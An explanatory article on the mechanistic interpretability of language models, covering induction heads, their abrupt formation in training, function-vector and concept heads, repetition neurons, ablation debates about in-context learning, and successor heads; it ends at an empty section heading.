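Besides what it learned in training, a language model must use information that appears only in its prompt. The best-understood parts that do this are induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. It needs no stored fact about the Dursleys, so it can also continue sequences that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in a transformer with two layers and no MLP blocks, which was simple enough for them to work out from the weights how the heads operate.

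### Why one layer is not enough

In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP blocks, each head follows three-token rules that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In each rule, an earlier token A and the current token B make token C more or less likely to come next. Because the QK matrix relates only A and B, and the OV matrix only A and C, some correct rules bring incorrect ones with them. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

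Most heads in these models copy, meaning that they mainly raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did this. Given the text "Mrs Dursley phoned Potter. Mrs", a copying head helps somewhat, because it can raise the probability of both "Dursley" and "Potter", which are both plausible after "Mrs". But it can't use the fact that "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

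The attention formula shows why. In the first layer, the vector at each position holds only the token's embedding $e$ and perhaps some information about position. Leaving out position and scaling, the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

$$e_t^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,e_s$$

The token just before $s$ does not appear in this formula. The head would need $e_{s-1}$ there to prefer "Dursley" because it came after "Mrs", and in a standard transformer only an earlier layer can supply it. Attending a fixed distance back would not help either, because the distance between two repetitions varies.

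### How two heads solve the problem

In the two-layer model, a first-layer head called the previous-token head works at each position, where it attends mostly to the previous token and copies information about it to the current position. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token with the information copied to each position. The table shows the result for the last token of the example, assuming that each name is one token and that a special start token precedes the text.

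| Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Matches the current token, "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs | start token | No |
| Dursley | Mrs | Yes |
| phoned | Dursley | No |
| Potter | phoned | No |
| . | Potter | No |
| Mrs (current) | . | No |

The induction head therefore attends to "Dursley". Its OV matrix copies the token at that position rather than the mark, raising the logit of "Dursley".

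If $W_O'$ and $W_V'$ belong to the previous-token head, the induction head's score gains the term

$$e_t^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,(W_O'W_V')\,e_{s-1}$$

This term is large when the token at $t$ is the same as the token before $s$. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement key composition, because the second head computes its key, which represents the earlier position in the comparison, from the first head's output. In query composition, the first head's output affects the second head's query, which represents the current position. In value composition, it affects what the second head copies. Two heads linked only by value composition behave like one head that moves information in two steps, whereas key and query composition change which positions the second head attends to.

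The match also has to score high enough to outweigh all the other positions in the prompt combined. Suppose the matching position scores 5 and all others score 0. With seven positions, including the start token, the softmax gives the match 96% of the attention, but with 512 positions it gives the match only 23%. If nothing matches, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model attend to the start token and add almost nothing to the prediction.

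Other models may find the earlier passage differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 uses query composition. An earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there, which again leads to "Dursley". This requires a model that adds positional information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does.

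### Evidence from the weights and from random text

To find heads that work together, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of one head's output another head can read. With $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ for the later head and $W_{OV}'=W_O'W_V'$ for the earlier one, their score for key composition is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}'\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}'\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model, only some second-layer heads stood out, and all of them composed with the same previous-token head. A software bug affected the published figure of these scores, and they later added a corrected version.

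A high score means only that the second head can read what the first one writes. To test whether the two heads match and copy tokens, the researchers used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table that links attended tokens to output logits is a weighted group of tokens that raises its own logits if the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive and lowers them if it is negative. One summary of the whole table is

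$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lvert\lambda_i\rvert}$$

A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues and scores close to 0, while a matrix with only positive real eigenvalues scores 1. The same test applies to the matching term in the attention score. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both tests. Elhage and colleagues had picked these heads for the size of their composition scores, which does not indicate the sign of the eigenvalues, so the selection did not guarantee this result.

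The eigenvalue measure is imperfect, as "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" acknowledges. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) would get a perfect score because its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but the first token lowers its own logit because the top-left entry is −1.

The simplest evidence comes from a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics learned in training can't predict the next token in such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in earlier copies, so they must do more than pair words that often occur together.

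In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a test of how well simple rules describe these heads. His group trained similar two-layer models and replaced the heads' attention with idealised rules. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating that head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the start token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The rules therefore account for almost all of what the previous-token head contributes, but leave about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

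### Scores for finding the heads in larger models

MLP blocks make it much harder to work out the mechanism from a model's weights, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

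The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that the head gives to the right place. For a random block of $P$ tokens shown twice, it is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=P+1}^{2P}A_{t,\,t-P+1}$$

Position $t-P$ holds the earlier copy of the current token, and position $t-P+1$ holds the token that followed that copy. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over a 50-token block shown twice would score about 0.014.

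The copying score measures how much a head directly raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. In small attention-only models, it agrees well with the eigenvalue measure.

A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights, one head scored 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying. When the prompt gave the same sentence in English, French and German, this head attended to the next word's equivalents in the earlier languages. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process the head's output further, which the copying score would not capture because it is based on direct effects. Models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit, so they don't meet the definition of an induction head.

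### An abrupt change during training

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models at many points in training, with one training run per model. The small models had 1 to 6 layers, with or without MLP blocks. The larger models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion weights.

They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss on the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so a lower loss later in the text means that the model benefits from what it has read. For models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the probability of the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. (Their technical details put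 the change somewhat earlier in the small models, at 1 to 3 billion tokens.)

Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, when several heads went from almost no attention on the right token to a great deal. The loss curve also has a visible bump there. Unlike the others, the one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning stayed poor.

Individual predictions changed in ways consistent with the mechanism. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" where the name recurs. They became worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". A general improvement in language modelling would not obviously make that prediction worse, so the change is some evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from a single passage.

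The timing alone is weaker evidence, because another change could have caused both the heads and the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may learn to combine layers in general at this point, which would allow many other mechanisms to form too. The timing is also known less precisely for the larger models. The small models have 200 snapshots each, about 50 million tokens apart, but the larger ones have only 14 or 15, each taken after about twice as much training as the one before. Training doubles between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so that window contains only about one of those snapshots.

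Changes in the training settings probably did not cause the transition. The researchers reduced weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, only after the transition in the small models. However, the initial increase in the learning rate, which ended at 1.5 billion tokens, did overlap with the transition. Small models trained only on books went through the same transition.

### Changing the architecture to move the transition

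A more direct test was to make induction heads easier to form. If the need for a second head holds them back, giving each position access to the previous token should remove the obstacle. Olsson and colleagues did this by blending each position's key $k_s$ with the one before it:

$$\tilde k_s=a\,k_s+(1-a)\,k_{s-1}$$

The model learns a separate value of $a$, between 0 and 1, for each head. In a one-layer model, the attention score now contains the missing term $e_{s-1}$, so a single head can match "Mrs" with the token before "Dursley".

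One-layer models with these "smeared" keys showed the abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models never did. Two-layer models with smeared keys improved earlier than ordinary ones with the same training. This is much better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed something specific and the transition moved as predicted. However, smeared keys help with any computation that depends on two neighbouring tokens, so the experiment does not completely isolate induction. Olsson and colleagues trained such models only with one and two layers, and they regard the result as weak evidence about large models. The result also does not settle their broader claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, including learning a task from a few examples.

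### Why the heads take time to form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the training process mathematically for a very small model. The prompt contains $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the model must give that item's label. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP blocks. To keep the mathematics manageable, they have each layer append its output to the residual stream instead of adding it as a normal transformer does.

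They prove that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is, if all weights start at zero and every training step uses the average over all possible prompts. In their experiments, only three of these 19 quantities became large:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
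- $\gamma$ makes the model output the label it has found.

Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the head formed slightly faster than before, so it can form without changes to the other 16.

The three develop in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. At first, attention is spread over the whole prompt, so the second layer returns an average of all items and labels. The right label is a small part of this average, so the training signal to increase $\gamma$ is weak. It is proportional to $1/N$, and $\gamma$ therefore emerges in a time proportional to $N$. The signal for $\beta$ is proportional to $1/N^2$, because it also depends on the untrained first layer, which dilutes the right item among about $N$ others. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, the signal for $\alpha$ is strong, so $\alpha$ grows quickly and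 completes the head.

For long prompts, the total training time is therefore proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long. This may explain the delay and sudden improvement in Olsson and colleagues' models, because a head with one part missing is of little use.

The proof of the timing also assumes that only the three quantities can change, that all items and labels are perpendicular to each other, and that the final item always belongs to the last pair. Unlike the items in lists of pairs, words in natural text tend to recur in clusters. Muşat and colleagues suggest that this clustering might shorten the effective length of the prompt and make induction easier to learn, but they leave that to future work.

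### When a token has had several successors

The basic rule gives no clear answer if the same token has been followed by different tokens. In a text about San Antonio and San Francisco, a head that treats all earlier occurrences of "San" alike will make both "Antonio" and "Francisco" more likely. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, found induction heads that can choose between the two.

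The test sequences used random tokens so that the models could not rely on ordinary language. A simple version repeats three blocks, "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", many times in random order. In the second block "c" is followed by "a", but in the third it is followed by "b", so the model must take into account what came before "c" to predict the next token. A harder version arranges these blocks into larger blocks, which also repeat.

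Saanum and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. They identified induction heads by the usual method, with random tokens repeated twice, and checked which earlier successor each head attended to. Static induction heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to successors from any block. Adaptive induction heads, in later layers, increasingly attended to successors from the right kind of block as the sequence went on. Saanum and colleagues found the same distinction in four other models, including a Llama and a Gemma model.

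The pattern also appeared in ordinary English. One prompt linked San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ended with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head in layer 19 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head in layer 2 attended to both about equally. Tests on 32 prompts supported this result. The model may have learned in training that the Alamo is in San Antonio, so the example shows that the head uses context but not that all the relevant information came from the prompt.

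When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance on the artificial sequences. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way of predicting part of the sequence. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The induction heads as a group therefore matter for the task, but we can't tell from this ablation how much the adaptive heads contribute, because it removed the static ones too.

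### How an induction head uses longer context

An adaptive head's weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt, so any change in its attention must come from its input. Saanum and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of other heads to predict whether the current block was the same kind as the previous one. For the simple blocks, probes on several heads were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy was lower for the larger blocks, and the heads that carried information about them were in later layers.

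One of these "context-matching" heads, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looked like an ordinary previous-token head. After its removal, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to successors but almost completely lost its preference for those from the right block. If the layer-13 head had supplied only the identity of the preceding token, removing it should have made the induction head worse at finding successors of any kind.

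This makes sense if the previous-token head copies more than the identity of the previous token. By layer 13, the vector at the previous position can already contain information that other heads moved there from earlier positions, and copying the vector forward passes some of that information on. A different previous-token head may have supplied the basic one-token match, which would explain why the induction head could still find successors. The ablation is causal evidence for a link between these two heads, but it covers only one pair.

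### Where induction heads sit in the stack

The mechanism requires the previous-token head to be in an earlier layer than the induction head, but it doesn't require a particular layer for either. Olsson and colleagues found different placements in models of different sizes. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026), a study of a newer type of attention, reports another placement.

| Study | Model | Where the induction heads are |
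|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small, attention only | The last layer |
| Olsson and colleagues | 5 or 6 layers, with MLP blocks | Mostly the second-to-last layer |
| Olsson and colleagues | 24 or 40 layers, with MLP blocks | Mostly in the first half |
| S and colleagues | 24 layers, compressed attention | All five in layer 12 |

The model in the last row uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design from the DeepSeek models. In ordinary attention, every head computes its keys and values directly from the residual stream. Here, each layer first compresses the 512 numbers in the stream at each position into 128 that all its heads share. The heads compute their values and most of each key from these 128 numbers, while a separate path carries information about position.

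S and colleagues suggest that this shared vector explains why the induction heads are together. An induction head needs the mark from the previous-token head for its key and the token's own identity for its value, and both must fit into the compressed vector. Preserving both in one layer may be more efficient than doing so in several. Strong previous-token heads appeared in earlier layers, including layers 2, 3 and 10, as the mechanism requires.

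The explanation is plausible, but results from a single model with 114 million weights are not enough to establish it. The researchers contrast their result with the spread-out heads in Olsson and colleagues' models, but the small attention-only models in that study also had their induction heads in a single layer. A fair comparison would need a second model that differs only in its type of attention.

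The scores are also hard to compare. S and colleagues used 50 passages of 64 tokens from simple children's stories, and the five heads scored between 0.19 and 0.25. Many words in such passages have no earlier occurrence to match, so even a good induction head would score lower than on repeated random tokens. The concentration in layer 12 is convincing for this model because no other layer showed a comparable signal, but repeated random tokens would show more clearly how closely the heads follow the induction rule.

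## How much of in-context learning induction heads explain

Induction heads continue repeated phrases by copying, but language models can also pick up other patterns from a prompt. After a few pairs of words and their opposites, for example, a model can give the opposite of a new word. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers, which would require the heads to match more than identical tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest a "fuzzy" rule, in which a head finds an earlier passage similar to the current one and predicts something similar to what followed it.

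Later ablation studies seem to contradict each other on this claim, in large part because they measured different things and counted different heads as induction heads.

### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded how strongly each of their arguments supports the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and the stronger claim that they account for most of it. The table shows the grades for the stronger claim.

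| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | None |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility only |
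| The known mechanism should help | Weak | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy only |

The timing argument relies on an abrupt transition early in training, when more than 75% of the final in-context learning forms, by the measure used in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads". But in large models this transition ends after perhaps 1–2% of training, so other mechanisms have plenty of time to take over. The "smeared keys" experiment was the one that changed the architecture.

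The strongest evidence came from ablation, which suggested that induction heads produce almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with MLP blocks, because in-context learning there can also come from heads and MLP blocks working together. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, where the claim matters most.

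For its fourth argument, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" looked for induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that also did something more abstract. Besides the translation head, it describes one that helped to classify items. The prompt contained lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category, compared with 25% if attention were spread evenly over four equally common categories. The same head scored 0.94 on prefix matching with random tokens. This makes the fuzzy rule plausible, but a few selected heads can't show how much of in-context learning works this way.

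The argument from mechanism has the same limit, since it shows that induction heads must help with some predictions but not how many. The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones because their measurements look much alike. Olsson and colleagues caution that large models have more heads, and so more room for other mechanisms.

Their overall grade for the strong claim in large models is "medium, correlational". Only the timing argument reaches that grade.

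### Two measures with one name

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several examples of a task and the model must solve a new case. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged the distinction and chose loss because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks.

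The in-context learning score can easily diverge from few-shot ability. An induction head improves the score by lowering the loss each time a name recurs in a long article, even though the article contains no task. If a model picks up a task within the first few dozen tokens, the score doesn't reflect this because measurement starts at the 50th token. After the transition, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. Larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Since few-shot ability generally improves with size, the score is probably a poor guide to it.

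### Function vectors and the heads that carry them

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports another mechanism for few-shot learning, in which a few attention heads condense the examples into a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". Later layers then carry out the task on the new word.

To find these heads, they ran a model on many prompts for the same task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Let $\bar a^t$ be this average for head $a$ and task $t$. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might appear with "small", and the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. The head's score is the rise in the right answer's probability when its average output replaces its actual output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$:

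$$S(a)=P(y\mid\tilde p,\ a\leftarrow\bar a^t)-P(y\mid\tilde p)$$

Todd and colleagues averaged this over prompts and tasks and took the highest-scoring heads as a set $\mathcal A$. In GPT-J the set had 10 of the model's 448 heads. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^t$$

They tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation.

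| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples, so they show how much of its normal success the vector recovers. The vector also works outside the prompt format it came from. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's opposite in 61.1% of cases, compared with none without the vector.

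Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers further processing rather than supplying the answer. If so, the knowledge of which words are opposites must be at least partly elsewhere. The test shows only that the vector is often sufficient to start a task. Testing whether few-shot learning needs these heads requires ablating them.

### Removing one kind of head while keeping the other

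In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction on repeated random tokens and for function vectors on 26 few-shot tasks, then selected the top 2% of heads on each score.

Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. Seven models had no overlap between the two groups, and the other five had 5–15%. But the scores were related. A typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked around the same percentiles for function-vector score.

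Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation and tested the models on 19 other tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, which in turn did more damage than removing random heads. They repeated the test without removing any induction heads that ranked in the top 2% for function vectors, or any function-vector heads that ranked in the top 2% for induction. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in performance, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

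A few shared heads can produce the first result. Suppose that two of the top ten induction heads are also function-vector heads and contribute 15 points of accuracy each, while the other eight contribute 0.5 each. Removing all ten would lower accuracy by 34 points, but removing only the other eight would lower it by 4.

The token-loss difference, Yin and Steinhardt's name for Olsson and colleagues' measure, gave the opposite result. In models with at least 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads, though the gap was less clear in larger models. In the smallest models, neither removal had a clear effect. This is slightly at odds with Olsson and colleagues' findings, for which the best evidence comes from small models, but their experiments did not use the exclusion rule.

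Function-vector heads have an advantage in this comparison because they are chosen for how much they help the model answer few-shot prompts correctly, while induction heads are chosen only for where they attend. Using different tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. A fairer test would also choose induction heads for their effect on the output.

### Heads that change roles during training

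Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else. They argue against this because few-shot accuracy falls even when they remove only function-vector heads with low induction scores. But they count a score as low unless it is in the top 2%, so a head at the 95th percentile still qualifies. Many function-vector heads rank around there, so the experiment doesn't rule out the combined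 explanation.

Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads appeared. The function-vector heads therefore cannot explain the early improvement, but Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may.

### Tasks that depend on induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and came to a very different conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Their tasks used meaningless labels, so the models had to learn from the prompt what each label meant. In the repetition task, sequences such as "X H X H" were labelled "Foo" and random ones "Bar". In a word-pair task, a fruit paired with an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture paired with a profession was "Bar". They used mean ablation to remove the heads with the highest prefix-matching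 scores. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B.

| Task | Intact model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
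| Word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

Removing about 30 of 1,024 heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern, but its accuracy usually fell less. On the repetition task, it fell from 88.1% to 72.5%.

The repetition task favours induction heads because the model must notice a repeated pattern within each item before it can learn the label. The word pairs are better evidence of learning from examples. In the two-label version, examples such as "mango monkey" did not appear when the query was "mango shark", so the model had to match categories, and the large loss at 3% therefore supports the fuzzy rule.

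Crosbie and Shutova also tested models on ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of induction heads reduced this improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. The effect was smaller or absent on some other tasks, such as detecting hate speech.

To test what the heads were doing, they left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending, in those heads, to tokens that had followed similar ones. Accuracy on the repetition task fell to 65.3% with 1% of heads blocked, not far from the 59.7% when those heads were removed. This shows that the heads depend on that attention pattern, but it doesn't separate induction from function vectors, because the block stops the final colon from attending to the labels after earlier colons, and Todd and colleagues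 found that function-vector heads also attend mostly to the answers in the examples.

### Repetition neurons

MLP neurons contribute to the same tasks. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) started from 1,000 texts in which a model had begun to repeat itself. They compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after, and called the neurons with the largest increase "repetition neurons".

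Researchers zeroed 250 repetition neurons at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons. They then tested the model on ten-example versions of Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks, measuring recall separately for items with and without a pattern. Removing neurons from the last fifth of the layers lowered recall on patterned items by 38 to 68 percentage points. Removing neurons from the middle layers lowered it by at most 7 points and also reduced unwanted repetition in generated text. The researchers had not used these tasks to select the neurons, so this is good evidence that the late neurons matter for both repetition and classification.

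Removing 3% of induction heads lowered recall on patterned items by 53 to 77 points but raised it on unpatterned items. On the task of recognising sequences such as "X B V B X", recall fell by 75 points for patterned items and rose by 38 for unpatterned ones. Because there were equal numbers of each, overall accuracy fell by only about 19 points. Much of the loss therefore came from the model answering "Bar", the label for unpatterned items, more often. This fits a model that can no longer detect the pattern but can still use the labels.

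Removing both the heads and the late neurons cut recall on patterned items by over 90% on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer a cascade, in which induction heads detect repetition and then activate the neurons. The result supports this only weakly, because if the neurons acted only on a signal from those heads, removing both should do no more damage than removing the heads alone. A cascade is still possible if the remaining 97% of heads supply part of the signal, but two partly independent contributions would explain the result just as well.

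### Copying a word or copying its meaning

An induction score based on random tokens can miss heads that copy larger units. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words and names in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They saved each head's output just before a repeated word and copied it into a run where that word had not appeared earlier. "Waxwing", for instance, may consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If the copied output made "ax" more likely as the token after next, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

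Heads with high scores on this test, called concept induction heads, attend mainly to the end of the earlier word, not to the next token. Few also ranked high as ordinary induction heads. Patching for random tokens two places ahead had at most a third of the effect, so concept heads don't just copy several tokens in a row.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words, followed by the beginning of a second list that repeated or transformed them. The results for Llama-2-7B under mean ablation were:

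| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Models can still copy English words after either ablation because both routes can copy them. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it often paraphrased instead. Llama-3-8B, for example, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the routes was weaker when each word was a single token, and removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

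Concept heads and function-vector heads are related, and in each of the two Llama models, one head ranked first on both scores. But concept heads mostly carry what to translate, while function-vector heads carry the task. When Feucht and colleagues patched concept heads from one translation prompt into another, the model translated a different word into the same target language. When they patched function-vector heads, it translated the same word into a different language.

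Some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had scored highly as token heads earlier in training. This resembles the change that Yin and Steinhardt saw in function-vector heads, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

### What would settle the disagreement

The type of task explains much of the difference between these results. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the labels are always in the prompt, so a head can find a similar example and copy its label. In few-shot prompts for antonyms or capitals, the answer usually isn't there to copy. Saanum and colleagues' finding that induction heads are crucial for predicting repeated random sequences fits Crosbie and Shutova's results, as does the failure to copy nonsense in Feucht and colleagues' experiment. Feucht and colleagues' translation results fit those of Yin and Steinhardt.

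Model size is a less likely explanation, because Crosbie and Shutova found large effects in models bigger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The text used to compute the average for mean ablation may matter more. Yin and Steinhardt replaced a head's output with its average over few-shot tasks, which preserves whatever the head does on all such prompts. Crosbie and Shutova used an average over ordinary sentences, which also removes this shared behavior. However, Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with zero ablation and with outputs from other heads.

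Some heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not check for this overlap, so the shared heads may have caused much of the damage they measured. Yin and Steinhardt excluded the shared heads from the induction group, which could understate the role of induction. If those heads are the best induction heads and help by matching and copying, the exclusion wrongly attributes their effect to function vectors. Self-repair could also hide the effect of removing the remaining induction heads.

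A direct test would apply the exclusion rule to Crosbie and Shutova's tasks by removing induction heads with low function-vector scores. If accuracy still collapsed, those heads would have a large role in this kind of few-shot learning. If it did not, the shared heads would need closer study. One could replace each shared head's output with its average over prompts for the same task, with labels randomly reassigned to categories in each prompt. The average would keep the information common to the task but lose which label belongs to which category in a particular prompt. Good performance would then favour function vectors, and a collapse would favour copying from the examples.

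Neither test would show whether models need induction heads to develop function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

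## Successor heads: attention heads that give the next item in a series

An induction head can continue "Monday Tuesday" with "Wednesday" only if those words appeared in that order earlier in the text. Language models can also continue a series that hasn't appeared earlier, and Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, traced part of this ability to individual attention heads. These successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "5" into "6". Unlike a copying head, which needs no knowledge of the token it copies, a successor head must output a different token from the one it attends to. The order of the weekdays therefore has to be stored somewhere in the weights, so the finding concerns stored knowledge as well as attention.

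### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

The circuit has four parts. The embedding turns "Monday" into a vector, the first MLP block processes this vector, the head's OV matrix transforms the result, and the unembedding turns it into logits. If $e$ is the embedding of "Monday", and we leave out normalisation, the logit that the head gives to a token $w$ is

$$u_w\cdot W_OW_V\,\mathrm{MLP}_1(e)$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_1$ is the first MLP block. In a successor head, this number is high when $w$ is "Tuesday".

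Elhage and colleagues' tables for attention-only models had the same form without the MLP block. Including the block makes sense here because it comes so early in the model that its output depends mostly on the token at that position, so it acts as a second, richer embedding. The calculation requires no prompt. It shows what the head would add if it attended only to a position that held just this vector, and it leaves out what the layers in between would contribute.

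To find such heads, Gould and colleagues ran tokens from eight kinds of series through the circuit, including numbers, months, days and letters. A head's successor score is the share of these tokens for which it ranks the right next item first, and they call it a successor head if its score is above one half. A head that copies would score zero, because it would rank "Monday" first when given "Monday".

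Successor heads exist in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. There is at least one exception, since no head in GPT-2 Large passes the test. That model can presumably still count. It may spread the work over several heads that each fall short of the threshold, or it may use its MLP blocks, and the score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The score also doesn't measure the QK matrix, so a head could get a perfect score and still never attend to a number in real text.

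### The last digit as a direction

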